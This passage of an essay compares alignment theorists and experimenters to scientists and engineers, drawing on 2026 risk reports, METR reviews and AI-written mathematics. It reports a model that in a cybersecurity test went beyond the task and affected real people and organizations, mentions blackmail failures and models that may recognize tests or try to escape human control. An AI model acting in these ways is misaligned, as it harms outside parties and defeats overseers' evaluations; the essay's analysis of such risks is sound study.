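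evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, shows how much depends on this. The writer, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Hubinger used a graph by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, on which the difficulty of AI safety runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to the famous mathematical problem of P versus NP and finally to impossible. If alignment is like the steam engine, people who tinker will probably solve it. If it is more like P versus NP, they probably won't, however good their experiments are.

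### What more capable models change

Shimi's premise is less true than it was, because models can now do things that people previously had to imagine. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study by the evaluation group METR, that public models can succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour.

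In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on and the usual safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Nobody had trained it to misbehave for an experiment, as Millidge had proposed doing with small models. Researchers could study what it had done, and can now change the training and see whether a later model does the same.

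So the disease in Shimi's analogy has appeared, at least in a mild form, and both scientific and engineering methods work better than they did in 2021. But nobody has yet built the systems that worry people most. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds a problem that Shimi's disease did not have. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Cotra concludes that there is no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to escape human control. Shimi's argument is therefore weaker for present models but still largely holds for future ones.

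### The answers against four criteria

The table judges each answer by the criteria that historians and economists have used to separate scientists from engineers.

| Answer | Ranking of values | Form of output | Kind of knowledge | Disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists are scientists and experimenters are engineers | Good fit: theorists prize generality, employers prize methods that work | Poor fit: both groups mainly write papers and posts | Poor fit: experimenters test explanations, while many theorists observe nothing | Mixed: companies keep secrets, but so did MIRI |
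| Both are scientists, and the engineers train and sell models | Mixed: experimenters disagree about whether understanding comes first | Good fit: theorems, experimental reports and released models | Mixed: fits theory about current training better than theory about ideal agents | Mixed: the same company researchers publish some results and withhold others |
| The division is between engineering and philosophy | Good fit: each side thinks the other's work misguided | Mixed: theorists produce proofs as well as thought experiments | Good fit: one side studies existing systems and the other imagines future ones | No prediction |
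| Neither group can rely on the usual checks | No prediction | No prediction | Good fit: both argue from stand-ins for the systems they fear | No prediction |

Shimi's answer is compatible with any of the others, which is why its row has so few entries. Steinhardt's answer does best on the two criteria about what people think, and the comparison with physics does best on what they produce.

No answer accounts well for what researchers disclose, which seems to depend mostly on their employer. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Dasgupta and David would call this ordinary commercial secrecy, but MIRI, which had no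 product to protect, gave a similar reason for its own secrecy. An outsider can't easily tell whether commercial interest or concern about speeding up AI development matters more at a company that has both motives.

### A model that has not failed yet

Another METR review shows how far the usual engineering checks go. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out the company's argument about misalignment as a series of claims. One was that its models were very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supported this claim with its experience of earlier models and the results of its alignment tests.

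Engineers reason this way whenever they extend a design that has served well. The designers of the Tacoma bridge did too, and the wind destroyed it. Among the limitations Anthropic lists are that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as it gets larger, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The review was fairly brief and drew only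 on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A clean test record is not enough, because a model that passes every test could still fail many times in use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests. A model that misbehaves 0.3 percent of the time would pass all of them about once in twenty tries, so the testers can't confidently claim a rate below 0.3 percent. That rate would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Passing more tests would let the testers claim a lower rate, but only for situations like the ones tested, and only if the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

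Bridge engineers have the same problem, and they handle it with breaking tests and safety factors. To do the same, an alignment researcher would need to know what makes a model act against its users and how close a given model is to doing so. Experimenters have found some causes of particular failures, such as blackmail, but nothing as general as breaking stress. Theorists have general results, but they apply to agents that nobody has built. Neither group could supply what METR found missing, so the review supports Shimi's answer more than it supports any account that makes one group the engineers.

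### What theorists are for when proofs are cheap

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of results, written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with computer-checkable versions.

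This ought to upset the ranking in a community that honours people for proving theorems, and mathematicians were already arguing about what they valued. In September, 25 Fields medallists had declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI companies' goals differ deeply from those of mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. Some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb.

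Mathematicians also have to worry about how they reward discovery. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that he announced in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up, hoping that a younger mathematician would develop it. He later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone else's reason to do the work. This follows from the rule of priority that Dasgupta and David described, and an AI company could remove that incentive for hundreds of problems at once. A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has in effect asked AI companies to follow the rules of open science by publishing the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result and no longer testing hard problems on private models.

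In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman argues that mathematicians should change what they reward. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so they matter only because people decide that they do. He writes that if someone discovered how to make gold, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the same day. Proving a hard theorem used to settle most questions about importance. Mathematicians now have to decide openly which questions are worth asking, and Braverman thinks a machine can't decide what matters to people.

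Alignment theory already uses cheap proofs written by AI agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a researcher at the startup Resolution had agents write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a deep theorem in geometry. Singular learning theory, the source of Lau's learning coefficient, depends on this theorem. The researcher and the agents wrote a short plan and a detailed one of 112 pages, which the agents then carried out on their own. They produced about 600,000 lines of code in a week, for an estimated $135,000. The company has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

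Agent foundations may lose less to automated proving than pure mathematics does, because its hardest disputes were never about whether a proof was correct. For example, the objection to AIXI Labs' plans was to a theorem's assumptions. A machine could quickly prove theorems about a dozen variations on the off-switch game, but someone would still have to judge which variation resembles a real user with a real model.

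Braverman has in mind a different judgement, about what is interesting, which mathematicians can make for themselves. Whether a definition of safety captures the actual danger is largely a question of fact, and AI systems may get good at answering it. For now, alignment theorists have to turn "safe" into a statement precise enough to prove. This is similar to writing an aircraft's specifications, which Vincenti counted among the things engineers know how to do.
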